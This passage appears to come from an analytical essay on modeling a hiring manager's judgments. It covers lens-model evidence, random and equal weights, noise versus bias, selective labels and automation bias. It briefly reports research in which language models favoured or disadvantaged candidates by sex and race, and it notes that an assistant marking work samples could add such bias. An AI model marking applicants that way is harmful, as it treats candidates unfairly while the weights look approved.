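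Goldberg also built models from 123 patients and tested them on the other 738. The models were more accurate than the clinicians in 79% of the comparisons. When he built them from 86 patients, the figure was 72%. At the clinic where the psychologists were most accurate, models built from 50 profiles did better than the psychologists in 86% of the comparisons on the remaining 150, but models built from 33 did so in only 62%. The manager's 60 old applications might therefore be enough, especially as she has only 4 cues to weight and the clinicians had 11. In one of the seven groups of patients, however, the typical model was less accurate than the typical clinician (0.13 versus 0.20).

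Averaging the clinicians' ratings worked better than modeling them. The mean rating of all 29 clinicians reached an accuracy of 0.35, and a formula fitted to that mean reached 0.33. Averaging cancels noise as a formula does, but it keeps whatever the clinicians know beyond the weighted sum. The manager doesn't have 28 colleagues to consult, but she could score each application on four separate days, without looking at her earlier scores, and average the results. This would take four times the work, but it would cut her noise from 8 points to 4 and, if $C$ is 0, raise her accuracy from 0.42 to about 0.51, which is most of the formula's benefit.

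Goldberg recommended modeling a judge only where nobody has usable records of outcomes. Where records exist, a formula based on them should do better. In his data, a formula derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 clinicians. The formula adds three of the test scores and subtracts two others.

### How large the gain is across many tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results for 259 task environments from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' mean accuracy was 0.55, and their models' was 0.64. The models' figure is probably too high, because researchers tested the models on the same cases they used to fit them. Most of the tasks were also laboratory exercises, in which the experimenter often generates the outcomes from the cues, so the judge has no other useful information. The models' average advantage over the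 judges was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in the field.

The gain also shrank with expertise, averaging 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. Experts had a mean $C$ of 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, which fits the idea that experts use information that a weighted sum leaves out. The gain was also smaller when judges had to work out the cue values themselves (0.05) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.10). A hiring manager who marks her own interviews is closer to an expert than to a novice and works out the cue values herself, and both conditions went with smaller gains.

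Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, arguing that people seldom get either in real life. That left 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The models' average gain over the judges was 0.07, with 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices. They count the models ahead in 42 of the 52 tasks, but this seems to include ties, since the gains they list are positive in 35 tasks, round to zero at two decimals in 6, and are negative in 11. Two of the gains are very large (0.73 and 0.67) and come from the same eight students. Without them, the novices' average would be about 0.10.

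These averages are uncertain because many tasks had only a few judges. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.13 for the overall gain, from 0.03 to 0.20 for novices, and from −0.07 to 0.10 for experts, so the experts' true average gain could be zero or slightly negative. Kaufmann and Wittmann reply that their credibility intervals support the models. But a credibility interval describes how much the true gain varies from task to task, so it can't be used to tell whether the experts' average gain is above zero.

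Published studies might also overrepresent the models' successes. To check, Kaufmann and Wittmann used trim-and-fill, which assumes that the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average. If one side has too few, the method adds imaginary studies to balance it and recalculates the average. Here it added 12 tasks and raised the average gain from 0.07 to 0.10, whereas one would expect a drop if researchers had hidden the models' failures. The average for experts rose only to 0.04, and the average for tasks in which the outcome was a test score fell from 0.07 to −0.01. These are rough checks, because the method can't distinguish missing studies from uneven scatter with another cause.

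Whether novices or experts gain more is less certain than the averages suggest. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar distortions in a subset of 44 tasks, the estimated gain rose to 0.23 and the order reversed, with experts gaining more than novices (0.22 versus 0.17). Only one of their studies had novices and experts do the same tasks, four kinds of weather forecast, and the gain was zero in all four.

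Armstrong reviewed 11 comparisons and found that the model did better than the person in eight, equally well in two and worse in one. Some of the same studies appear in the meta-analyses, so his review isn't independent support. Two of his cases are close to hiring, though. In one, three interviewers rated 120 taped job interviews, and the researchers later compared the ratings with supervisors' reports on the 57 people who got jobs. The models did much better than two of the interviewers and tied with the third, but the interviewers were easy to outperform because their average correlation was only about 0.06.

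The one study in which models did worse than the judges was much larger, with 116 interviewers assessing 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli military. The interviewers' overall judgments predicted later disciplinary trouble slightly better than their models did (0.230 against 0.216). Armstrong points out that the interviewers favored independent conscripts, although independence had no obvious connection to discipline, and that the models applied this mistaken rule consistently. That may explain why the models did badly, but not why the interviewers did better, since they used the same rule. According to the lens model equation, if a judge's model has any accuracy, the judge can outperform it only when $C$ is positive. The interviewers must therefore have used something that a weighted sum of their six ratings did not capture.

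### Random weights do about as well

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes retracted his first explanation for these gains, writing "I was wrong." His first explanation was that experts follow sound principles but follow them poorly, and that a model extracts the principles. He had asked a research assistant to write a program that chose the weights at random, except that each cue had to count in the right direction. Higher college grades, for example, could only raise a student's predicted success. The program produced 10,000 sets of weights for each task.

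*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares results for five tasks. The figures are correlations with the actual outcome. The last column shows the correlations for weights fitted to known outcomes and then tested on new cases.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
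| Diagnoses, by Goldberg's clinicians | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

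On average, random weights matched or beat the judges in every task, and they beat the models of the judges in three of the five. Equal weights beat both the judges and their models in all five tasks. They also beat weights fitted to outcomes in three tasks, because those tasks had too few cases to estimate the weights well. Dawes advises at least 15 or 20 cases for each cue before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. With four cues, the manager would need to know how 60 to 80 people had performed.

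*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) compared experts' hiring judgments with random weights in three datasets totaling 847 cases. Random weights reliably beat the experts as long as the same weights applied to every applicant. In two of the datasets, the experts were no more accurate than one might expect from random weights that changed from one applicant to the next.

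Weights matter so little because different sets of weights produce similar totals, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. Suppose two uncorrelated cues are on the same scale, and the second should get twice the weight of the first. Someone who reverses the weights will still produce totals that have a correlation of 0.80 with the correct ones. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as good grades and good test scores might, the figure rises to 0.93. Equal weights give 0.95 even when the cues are uncorrelated.

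That first figure, 0.80, is also the manager's $G$. With two cues, she would get the same value by having their relative importance exactly backwards, so it is weaker evidence of good judgment than it sounded. With $R_e$ at 0.7, the backwards weights give an accuracy of 0.56 and equal weights give about 0.66.

### What is left of the person's own wisdom

These results show that almost any sensible formula would have produced most of the gain, which undercuts the idea that a model works because it captures the person's skill at weighing different factors. Dawes wrote that he was not yet willing to give up the "beautiful Pythagorean idea" of distilling an expert's essence into mathematics, though his table gives that idea little support.

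The person still contributes the choice of cues and the direction in which each one counts. Dawes's random weights relied on people for both. Dawes wrote in 1979 that the trick is to pick the right variables and then "know how to add." He describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when a regression combined them.

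The manager's wisdom may likewise lie in deciding to ask for a work sample and in knowing how to mark one. But her mistakes in choosing cues, such as penalizing career breaks, also carry over to the model.

This result also changes what an assistant can honestly tell her. A formula may be based on her own scores and be more accurate than she is, but using her scores is mostly not why it is more accurate. If she only wants accuracy, the assistant should also offer her a formula with equal weights, and prefer the one with her own weights only if it predicts better on cases with known outcomes.

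Two formulas can be equally accurate overall and still choose different people, so accuracy doesn't guarantee fidelity to a person's standards. In the example with two uncorrelated cues, the correct and the backwards weights rank about one in five pairs of applicants in opposite orders. If she thinks the work sample should count twice as much as the references, an equal-weight formula would sometimes pick an applicant she wouldn't, even if the formula had the better record. An assistant that claims to apply her standards therefore has to get her weights right, and evidence that models beat judges can't show whether it has done so.

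The right weights are hard to estimate when there are few cases and many features. Armstrong describes a model of how New Zealand judges sentence sex offenders. Researchers based it on 67 cases with 23 features and tested it on 22 of those cases. It was about as accurate as a model that gave every feature equal weight.

### The broken leg

In a 1954 book that started much of this research, Meehl gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts very reliably whether a professor will go to the movies on a given evening. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive but too rare to have a weight based on past data.

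In the lens model, knowledge of broken legs is part of $C$. It may add little to $C$ on average because such cases are rare, but still decide the few cases where it comes up. If the manager learned from a phone call that an applicant with a score of 85 had forged a reference, any sensible person would override the score.

The comparisons between judges and models give little evidence of how often this happens. Armstrong notes that no researcher had found the problem to be serious, but that is weak reassurance. As Dawes points out, both sides in the research on formulas and clinical judgment had the same recorded information, so the judges had few broken legs to find.

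People who may overrule a formula also need to recognize when they shouldn't. Suppose the manager's formula makes the right decision for 70% of ordinary applicants. The next 100 applicants include 3 broken legs, and she spots all of them. She also overrules the formula for 12 other people on hunches that are no better than chance. On average, those 12 reversals make 8.4 correct decisions wrong and 3.6 wrong decisions right, a net loss of 4.8. She gained only 3 from the real broken legs, so she would have done better never to overrule the formula. At these rates, overruling it helps only if she acts on no more than about 7 such hunches for every 3 broken legs she spots.

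The best direct evidence from hiring suggests that managers overrule job tests too often. In 2018 the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of 15 firms that had introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could ignore the test's recommendations, and the more often they did, the sooner their hires tended to leave. But the test was designed to predict performance, and overruling a formula fitted to one's own judgments might turn out differently. Because the study compared managers, it also can't show which of their exceptions were good.

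Dawes also argues that making exceptions can be unfair. If an admissions committee takes someone with a low score because of a special talent, it has to turn away someone with a higher score who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, if the manager wants to hire the applicant with 64 points because a former colleague praised his persistence, she should first find out what former colleagues of the applicant with 71 would say.

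It also matters whether her reason for overruling the formula is new information, such as a forged reference, which her cues don't include. If a candidate was impressive in person, the interview mark probably already counts that, and overruling the formula for that reason would count it twice.

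## Which errors consistent application keeps or makes worse

Some of the manager's inconsistency helped applicants. She usually took 6 points off applicants with a career break, but a random error sometimes gave those points back. A framework that copies her average way of scoring takes off the 6 points every time.

### What the average hides

For a bias $b$ and a random error $\varepsilon$ with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean squared error is

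$$E[(b+\varepsilon)^2] = b^2 + 2b\,E[\varepsilon] + E[\varepsilon^2] = b^2 + \sigma^2$$

The middle term drops out because the random errors average to zero. For applicants with career breaks, removing the noise cuts the total from 36 + 64 = 100 to 36. In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist calls this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it gives noise the same weight as bias.

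By this measure, the framework removes nearly two thirds of the error. But an applicant needs a score of 70, so a smaller error doesn't help someone who still scores below that.

| Applicant | Her average score | Rejected when she scores by hand | Rejected under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves 72, no career break | 72 | 40% | Never |
| Deserves 66, no career break | 66 | 69% | Always |
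| Deserves 80, career break | 74 | 31% | Never |
| Deserves 74, career break | 68 | 60% | Always |

Three of these four people now get the right decision every time. The fourth, who deserves a score of 74 and has a career break, used to have a 40% chance of an offer from each application, and a 78% chance of at least one offer after applying for three of her posts. Under the framework, this applicant is rejected however often they apply.

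The same thing happens in a larger group of 40 deserving applicants, 20 with career breaks and 20 without, where each set of 20 has one applicant at each whole-number score from 70 to 89. Scoring by hand, she wrongly rejects an average of 7.3 people with breaks and 3.4 without. Under the framework, wrongful rejections fall from about 11 to 6, but all 6 are of people with breaks. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful rejections would prefer the framework, but someone who also cares who is wrongly rejected might not.

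### Cues she never considered

She can see the career-break penalty in the formula, but an error that comes from a missing cue has no term there. Suppose her work sample is a timed writing task, and people working in a second language score 1.5 marks lower on it than their work on the job would justify. The formula multiplies the work sample by 4, so they all lose 6 points. She never thought about language, so neither a regression on her past scores nor an interview about her reasoning will show the problem. When she scored by hand, she might sometimes have noticed that an applicant was writing in a second language and read the sample more generously.

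Leaving out a cue can be unfair even when the person does it on purpose. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend before trial. Women reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories, ages and substance use, so a tool that ignores gender overestimates women's risk. Including gender would lead courts to detain fewer women without reducing public safety.

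A framework can also keep a cue that makes judgments less accurate. According to *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, people judge candidates less accurately from a file plus an unstructured interview than from the file alone. The manager's formula awards 3 points for every interview mark even if her interviews have this effect. It gives full weight to bad interviews that she may sometimes have ignored.

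The assistant can add errors of its own. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which leading language models favored female candidates and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. If the assistant marks the work samples itself, a similar bias in its marks could distort the scores while the weights still look exactly as she approved them.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

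Written rules cause a different kind of error because they only roughly match their purpose. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, analyzes a rule as a generalization that serves an underlying justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets irresponsible adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not bears or pigs.

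Suppose one of the manager's rules is to discount a bad reference if the applicant left after a dispute. The rule is meant to protect applicants from spiteful former bosses. But it wrongly discounts an accurate reference if the dispute was about missing money, and it fails to discount a spiteful reference if the applicant left quietly.

How much harm this does depends on how people treat the rule. Someone who treats it as a rule of thumb will drop it whenever it conflicts with its purpose, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. In rule-based decision-making, the generalization is "entrenched", meaning it counts as a reason for a decision even where it fails to serve its purpose. On his account, entrenchment rather than wording alone makes something a rule. The manager may have meant her remark about references as a rule of thumb. If the assistant saves the remark and applies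 it to the letter, the remark becomes a rule in Schauer's sense without her deciding that it should.

She is more likely to notice some of these failures than others. When the assistant tells her it has discounted a reference because of a dispute, she can read the reference and object. But if a spiteful reference falls outside the rule, the assistant reports nothing and the applicant gets a lower score.

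Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when it is written can later fail in a situation nobody foresaw. Schauer, following other legal philosophers, calls this open texture. For example, a manager who gave work samples the most weight when applicants had to write their own might now be favoring applicants who used a better chatbot.

### Rejected applicants leave no results

In hiring, much of the evidence that would expose these errors never appears. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarize their 1978 model of the illusion of validity, in which people stay confident in judgments with little or no accuracy. An employer sees how the people she hired turn out, but not how the people she rejected would have done. A high share of capable applicants, the proportion she selects, and the effect of being selected can also make her results look good.

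Suppose 60 of 100 applicants could do the job, and the manager's framework picks 20 of the 100 no better than a lottery would. On average, 12 of those 20 are capable, and training brings 4 of the other 8 up to standard. She sees 16 successes in 20 hires and concludes that her framework works. She has no way of knowing that 48 of the 80 people she turned away could have done the job without extra training.

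Treating people differently can make a prediction come true. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well. Their larger tips seem to confirm his judgment, though the service may have produced them. He could find out by serving some of these customers badly and some of the others well, but if his judgment is right, the experiment will cost him money. The manager would face the same problem if she gave her highest scorers the best training.

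Statisticians can often correct for an unbalanced sample by counting rare cases more heavily. When the manager scores by hand, she hires 40% of the applicants who deserve 74 and have a career break, so each one she hires can stand for 2.5 such applicants. Under the framework she hires none of them, so there is nobody to count more heavily. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections often fail when past decisions hide the outcomes of certain cases, even if the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest using the consistency of experts to help fill in the missing outcomes. That would be risky for the manager, because her framework makes her perfectly consistent whether or not she is right.

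Hiring records contain some evidence about the career-break penalty. People who score at least 70 despite it deserve at least 76, so as a group they should do better in the job than their scores predict. An assistant that learns from their job performance could overcorrect. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who demands more from Black applicants than from white ones. The Black applicants she hires are then unusually strong, so an algorithm trained only on the people she hired predicts high productivity for Black applicants in general, and it would hire more of them the more biased she is. A framework built from her scores alone would instead repeat her bias.

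### What inconsistency can teach

A manager who sometimes breaks her own rule learns things she would never learn by always following it. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models this formally. A recruiter repeatedly chooses whether to interview a stronger or a weaker type of candidate and is biased toward the weaker one, but random influences such as mood sometimes lead the recruiter to choose the stronger one. An algorithm then learns how often each type received a job offer. The records don't show who got an interview, so a candidate the recruiter never interviewed looks the same as one who failed the interview.

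Suppose 60% of the stronger candidates would pass an interview and 30% of the weaker ones. If the recruiter picks the stronger type 40% of the time, stronger candidates get offers in 24% of rounds (0.4 × 0.6) and weaker ones in 18% (0.6 × 0.3). The algorithm learns to prefer the stronger type and always picks it, which corrects the bias. If the recruiter picks the stronger type only 20% of the time, the figures are 12% and 24%, and the algorithm always picks the weaker type. The stronger candidates lose even their 20% chance, and the overall pass rate falls from 36% to 30%. The tipping point is

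$$q = \frac{p_{\text{weak}}}{p_{\text{weak}} + p_{\text{strong}}} = \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

where $q$ is how often the recruiter picks the stronger type and each $p$ is a pass rate. A wider gap in ability lowers the tipping point, so a few lapses are enough to expose a very costly bias, while a small one can survive a lot of noise.

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on its past interview results, and the experiment let the algorithm overrule experienced screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates whom only the algorithm chose were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than candidates whom both chose. As the model predicts, the largest gains came from people whom recruiters had seldom picked but judged inconsistently, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and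 people without a referral.

The manager may not get the same benefit. The company's algorithm learned from interview results, but a framework fitted only to her scores has no results to learn from, however inconsistent those scores are. She also hires far fewer people than a large company does.

Noise is also an inefficient way to gather evidence. Among the 40 deserving applicants above, the framework always puts 6 people with career breaks below the pass mark. Scoring by hand, she hires an average of 2 of those 6, but she also wrongly rejects about 7 of the other 34. If she instead used the framework for everyone and hired 2 of the 6 at random as an experiment, she would get the same evidence without wrongly rejecting any of the 34. If she turned out to be right about career breaks, she would have two employees who fall at most 6 points short of her standard.

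Computer scientists call this exploration, and Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested it in *Hiring as Exploration* on 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. They compared the firm's recruiters with two algorithms that choose whom to interview. The conventional algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm ranked applicants by an optimistic estimate of that chance, so if two people had the same prediction, the one whose prediction was less certain ranked higher. Both algorithms then learned from the interview results.

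| | Recruiters | Conventional algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of selected applicants whom the firm would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

Exploration therefore lowered the hiring rate by about 5 percentage points compared with the conventional algorithm, but the exploring algorithm still did far better than the recruiters. The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who were never interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues inferred their chances from similar applicants who were interviewed. That is reasonable here, since the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the data left out. But the study measured success by whether the firm hired someone, so any bias in the firm's later interviews would remain in the results.

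A single manager would learn slowly from her own hires. Suppose performance reviews use the same scale as her scores and vary by 12 points around what each person deserves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap, she would need about 30 hires with career breaks, even if she knew exactly how everyone else performs. She could learn faster from colleagues who use different rules, because they may hire people she would reject. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods for using such differences. If the firm gave her framework to every manager, it would lose this evidence as well.

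### Coherent judgments can be wrong

Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, explains that the psychologist Kenneth Hammond contrasted coherence with correspondence, his term for accuracy. A formula produces consistent scores by design, but this consistency is not evidence that the scores are right.

Li and colleagues fitted a model to the choices of recruiters at the Fortune 500 firm, much as an assistant might fit one to the manager's. Among applicants who got an interview, the model's scores had a very weak negative correlation with whom the firm hired. Applying that model consistently would have produced coherent choices with little or no value. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the recruiters, who may already have screened out the worst applicants, but Li and colleagues found no better results among applicants who had got past a stricter recruiter.

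Coherence sometimes goes with accuracy. Dunwoody describes a study of golf putting in which measures of the two were strongly correlated. Dunwoody also describes an argument that engineers design modern cockpits so that pilots reach accurate judgments mainly by keeping their information coherent. But a golfer sees where every ball stops, and engineers can test a cockpit's instruments against reality. The manager never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done, so she has much less reason to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy.

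A framework's agreement with past decisions can mislead for the same reason. In Cowgill's model, an algorithm that has learned all of a recruiter's bias matches the recruiter's records very well, and the match is worst where there is enough noise to correct the bias. A framework that predicts the manager's held-out scores almost perfectly has probably copied her penalty too.

### A visible bias is easier to find and remove

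However, people can find and fix a stable error more easily than a scattered one. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare a biased judge to a team whose shots all land in the same place, away from the target. Anyone can predict where the next shot will land and start looking for the cause, such as a bent sight.

Testing the framework for a career-break penalty is much easier than testing the manager. Someone could enter the same application twice, once with a break and once without, and the scores would differ by exactly 6 points. To test the manager, they would have to get her to score pairs of matched applications without noticing that they were matched. The difference within each pair would vary by about 11 points from noise alone, so they would need about 28 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the penalty.

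The framework also makes individual decisions easier to explain. Noise can hide the bias in a single decision, so Kahneman was too optimistic when he told Nesterak that people can recognize bias in one decision, whereas noise appears only in statistics. When the manager scores by hand, she rejects 60% of applicants who deserve 74 and have a career break, but she would reject 31% of them even without the penalty. About half of the rejections would therefore have happened anyway, and nobody could say which ones. Under the framework, the penalty explains every rejection in this group, because without it all of these applicants would score 74 and get the job.

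Someone still has to inspect the weights and interpret them. A weight of −6 doesn't prove that the framework is unfair, because only evidence about performance can show whether people with career breaks deserve to lose those points. It also doesn't show who gains from the framework. Cowgill points out that an algorithm can penalize inexperienced candidates and still help them, if the people it replaces penalized them more. In his experiment, the algorithm's actual effects on groups of candidates were often the opposite of what its weights suggested.

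Deleting a cue may also fail to remove its influence. Hertwig and colleagues describe an algorithm that chose patients for extra care without using their race. It used past health spending to estimate how ill people were, and because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it gave Black patients lower risk scores. The manager's marks for references could have the same effect. Suppose people returning from a career break have to rely on older references, which she marks 1 point lower because they contain less detail. Her formula multiplies that mark by 2, so even after she deletes the career-break penalty, a returning applicant who deserves 71 will score 69.

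## Whether people trust advice from their own framework too much

A returning applicant who scores 69 because of an older reference loses the job only if the manager goes along with the score. The manager has the file in front of her and can overrule the framework, so the harm its errors do depends on how she treats its advice.

### Automation bias, justified reliance and discounting

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, quote the standard definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

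The manager's rule about references could lead to both kinds of error. She makes a commission error if she hires someone because the assistant discounted an accurate reference, and an omission error if she skims a spiteful one because the assistant didn't flag it. Omission errors are probably the bigger worry when the framework is her own, because it flags the things she already looks for and tends not to flag what she overlooks. A colleague's checklist would have different gaps.

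A person can accept a lot of advice without showing automation bias, because reliance is justified when the advice is likely to be better than their own judgment of the case. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that people find this hard to judge for a single piece of advice, especially if nobody tells them how well the system performs. Even a known success rate can mislead when new cases differ from the ones it was measured on.

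For yes-or-no decisions there is a simple benchmark. Whenever a person and an aid disagree, exactly one of them is right, so any difference in their overall accuracy has to come from those cases. If they disagree in a share $d$ of all cases, then

$$\text{share of disagreements in which the aid is right} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{aid}} - a_{\text{person}}}{2d}$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy. In the earlier example, the manager picked the better of two random applicants 64% of the time and her formula did so 69% of the time, on the assumption that her departures from it were pure noise. The two would rank about 23% of pairs in opposite orders, and the formula would be right in 61% of those. Siding with it every time would be justified reliance, even though it would be wrong in nearly four disagreements out of ten.

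People trained to use language models still make commission errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnose six written cases with access to ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored about 73% on average, while those who received only correct recommendations scored about 85%. The second group had good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may be due to the good advice helping them rather than the errors misleading the first group.

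People also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice. Researchers measure this by asking for an estimate, giving advice, and asking again:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a person gives advice is how far they move from their own estimate toward it, from 0% if they ignore it to 100% if they adopt it. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the best general policy is to move halfway. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way.

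If the manager's departures from the formula really are noise, she would do best to rely entirely on its score. If she moved only a third of the way toward it, her noise would fall only from 8 points to 5.3. She could therefore trust the framework too little on ordinary applicants and still trust it too much on those with career breaks.

### Aids that make the same mistakes as people

An aid built from someone's own judgments will share many of that person's mistakes. In experiments on three tasks, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) tested how shared mistakes affect trust, in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. They used 305 participants' answers to find out where people typically go wrong, and gave advice to the other 596. All the aids were equally accurate, but some erred on the cases people usually get wrong, some at random, and some on the cases people usually get right.

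Participants rated the aids with human-like errors as more accurate, although these aids were no more accurate. They also took advice that contradicted their own answer more often from a similar aid (43% of the time) than from a dissimilar one (26%). The dissimilar aids still changed more decisions overall because they disagreed with people more often. At those rates, a dissimilar aid changes more decisions if it disagrees more than about 1.7 times as often as a similar one. If a similar aid disagreed with 10 of the manager's 100 decisions and a dissimilar one with 40, she would change about 4 decisions for the first and 10 for the second.

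The 43% isn't necessarily a sign of overtrust, because an accurate aid that seldom disagrees with a person deserves more attention when it does. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and each of two aids is right 75% of the time. By the benchmark above, an aid that disagrees with the person in 10% of cases is right in 75% of those disagreements, while one that disagrees in 40% of cases is right in only 56%. This holds only if the aid is more accurate than the person. If both are right 70% of the time, the aid is right in half of their disagreements, however rare they are. If the aid is less accurate, its rare disagreements are mostly mistakes. Participants who had no way to check the aids' accuracy couldn't know which of these situations they were in.

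The same pattern appears in moral choices. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), people decided which patient should get a kidney, some of them with recommendations from an AI. An AI with dissimilar values affected decisions more overall, but when the person and the AI disagreed, people changed their minds more often if the AI's values were similar to theirs. The effect depended on the values the recommendations displayed, not on whether people perceived the AI as similar to them. So a user might give extra weight to advice from a like-minded AI without noticing the similarity. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) found that its 89 participants also placed more trust in the agents whose values they rated as closer to their own.

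### Consistency taken as a sign of competence

Consistency, rather than similarity, may explain why people follow advice. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022), participants opened one of ten boxes 70 times in a row. Each box gave points that varied around its own hidden average, so people had to divide their choices between exploring unfamiliar boxes and returning to the best one they had found. The 587 people in the analysis played three rounds alone, which showed how much each of them liked to explore. They then played three more, most of them with an algorithm that recommended a box before every choice.

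The algorithm ranked the boxes by a score,

$$q = \hat{\mu} + \phi\,\hat{\sigma},$$

in which $\hat{\mu}$ is a box's estimated average, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the remaining uncertainty about that average, and $\phi$ sets how much the uncertainty counts in the box's favor. One version had a $\phi$ of 0.4 and mostly stuck with the best box. Another had a $\phi$ of 3.3 and kept sending people to boxes they had rarely opened. In simulations both earned the same average of about 61 points, so neither was the better advisor. A balanced version, with 1.4, earned 62.

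Participants' choices matched the advice of the algorithm that stuck with the best box 57 times out of 70, the balanced algorithm's 54 times, and the exploring algorithm's 35 times. People who liked to explore did not favor the exploring algorithm. Participants who explored less than their algorithm seemed to follow it less the more they differed from it, but about four fifths of that effect disappeared once Bao and colleagues accounted for how often the algorithm switched its recommendation.

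Matches measure trust only roughly, because an algorithm that keeps recommending the best box will often pick the one a person was about to open anyway. Bao and colleagues therefore also fitted a model of each participant's own decision process. In the published version of the study, Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) again report that participants showed no preference for algorithms that matched their tendencies but were more willing to follow consistent ones. They suggest that people may take consistency as a sign of competence, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

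If they are right, people give a framework built from their own judgments too much credit for being consistent, since any formula is consistent, whatever its weights. The manager knows that her own scores are inconsistent, so the framework's consistency may impress her and lead her to trust its career-break penalty too.

The result is also a problem for the experiment proposed earlier, in which she would hire a few people who fall below the pass mark to find out whether her penalty is justified. An assistant that recommended this would seem erratic compared with one that always applied the 70-point line. Participants tended to ignore the exploring algorithm even though those who had it earned slightly more than those who played alone (60.0 points against 58.9, a difference just short of statistical significance).

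### When the alternative is one's own estimate

People choose an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's more often than over their own. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would decide their bonus in a task about airline traffic from US states. Of those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. They chose before seeing any information about the state, so attachment to an answer they had already worked out can't explain the difference.

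The label alone makes a difference too. In another of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds. They moved 45% of the way toward it when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

A score computed from the manager's own weights doesn't fit neatly on either side of the comparison. She might treat it as an algorithm's estimate and stick with her own. Or she might treat it as her own considered view, worked out more carefully than she could manage when busy, and the usual preference for one's own judgment would then make her more likely to trust it. The second seems more dangerous, because the habit of discounting outside advice would no longer protect her from a bad score. Logg and colleagues' experiments don't show which reaction is more common, since none of the algorithms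 in them was built from the participant's own reasoning.

Experience also affects how people take advice. When Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasts and advice to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public, the professionals discounted nearly all of the advice. Among participants given an algorithm's advice, the lay people ended up more accurate than the professionals. An experienced manager may therefore be more likely to ignore her framework than to obey it. She may lose little by ignoring it, since experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data gained almost nothing from models of themselves.

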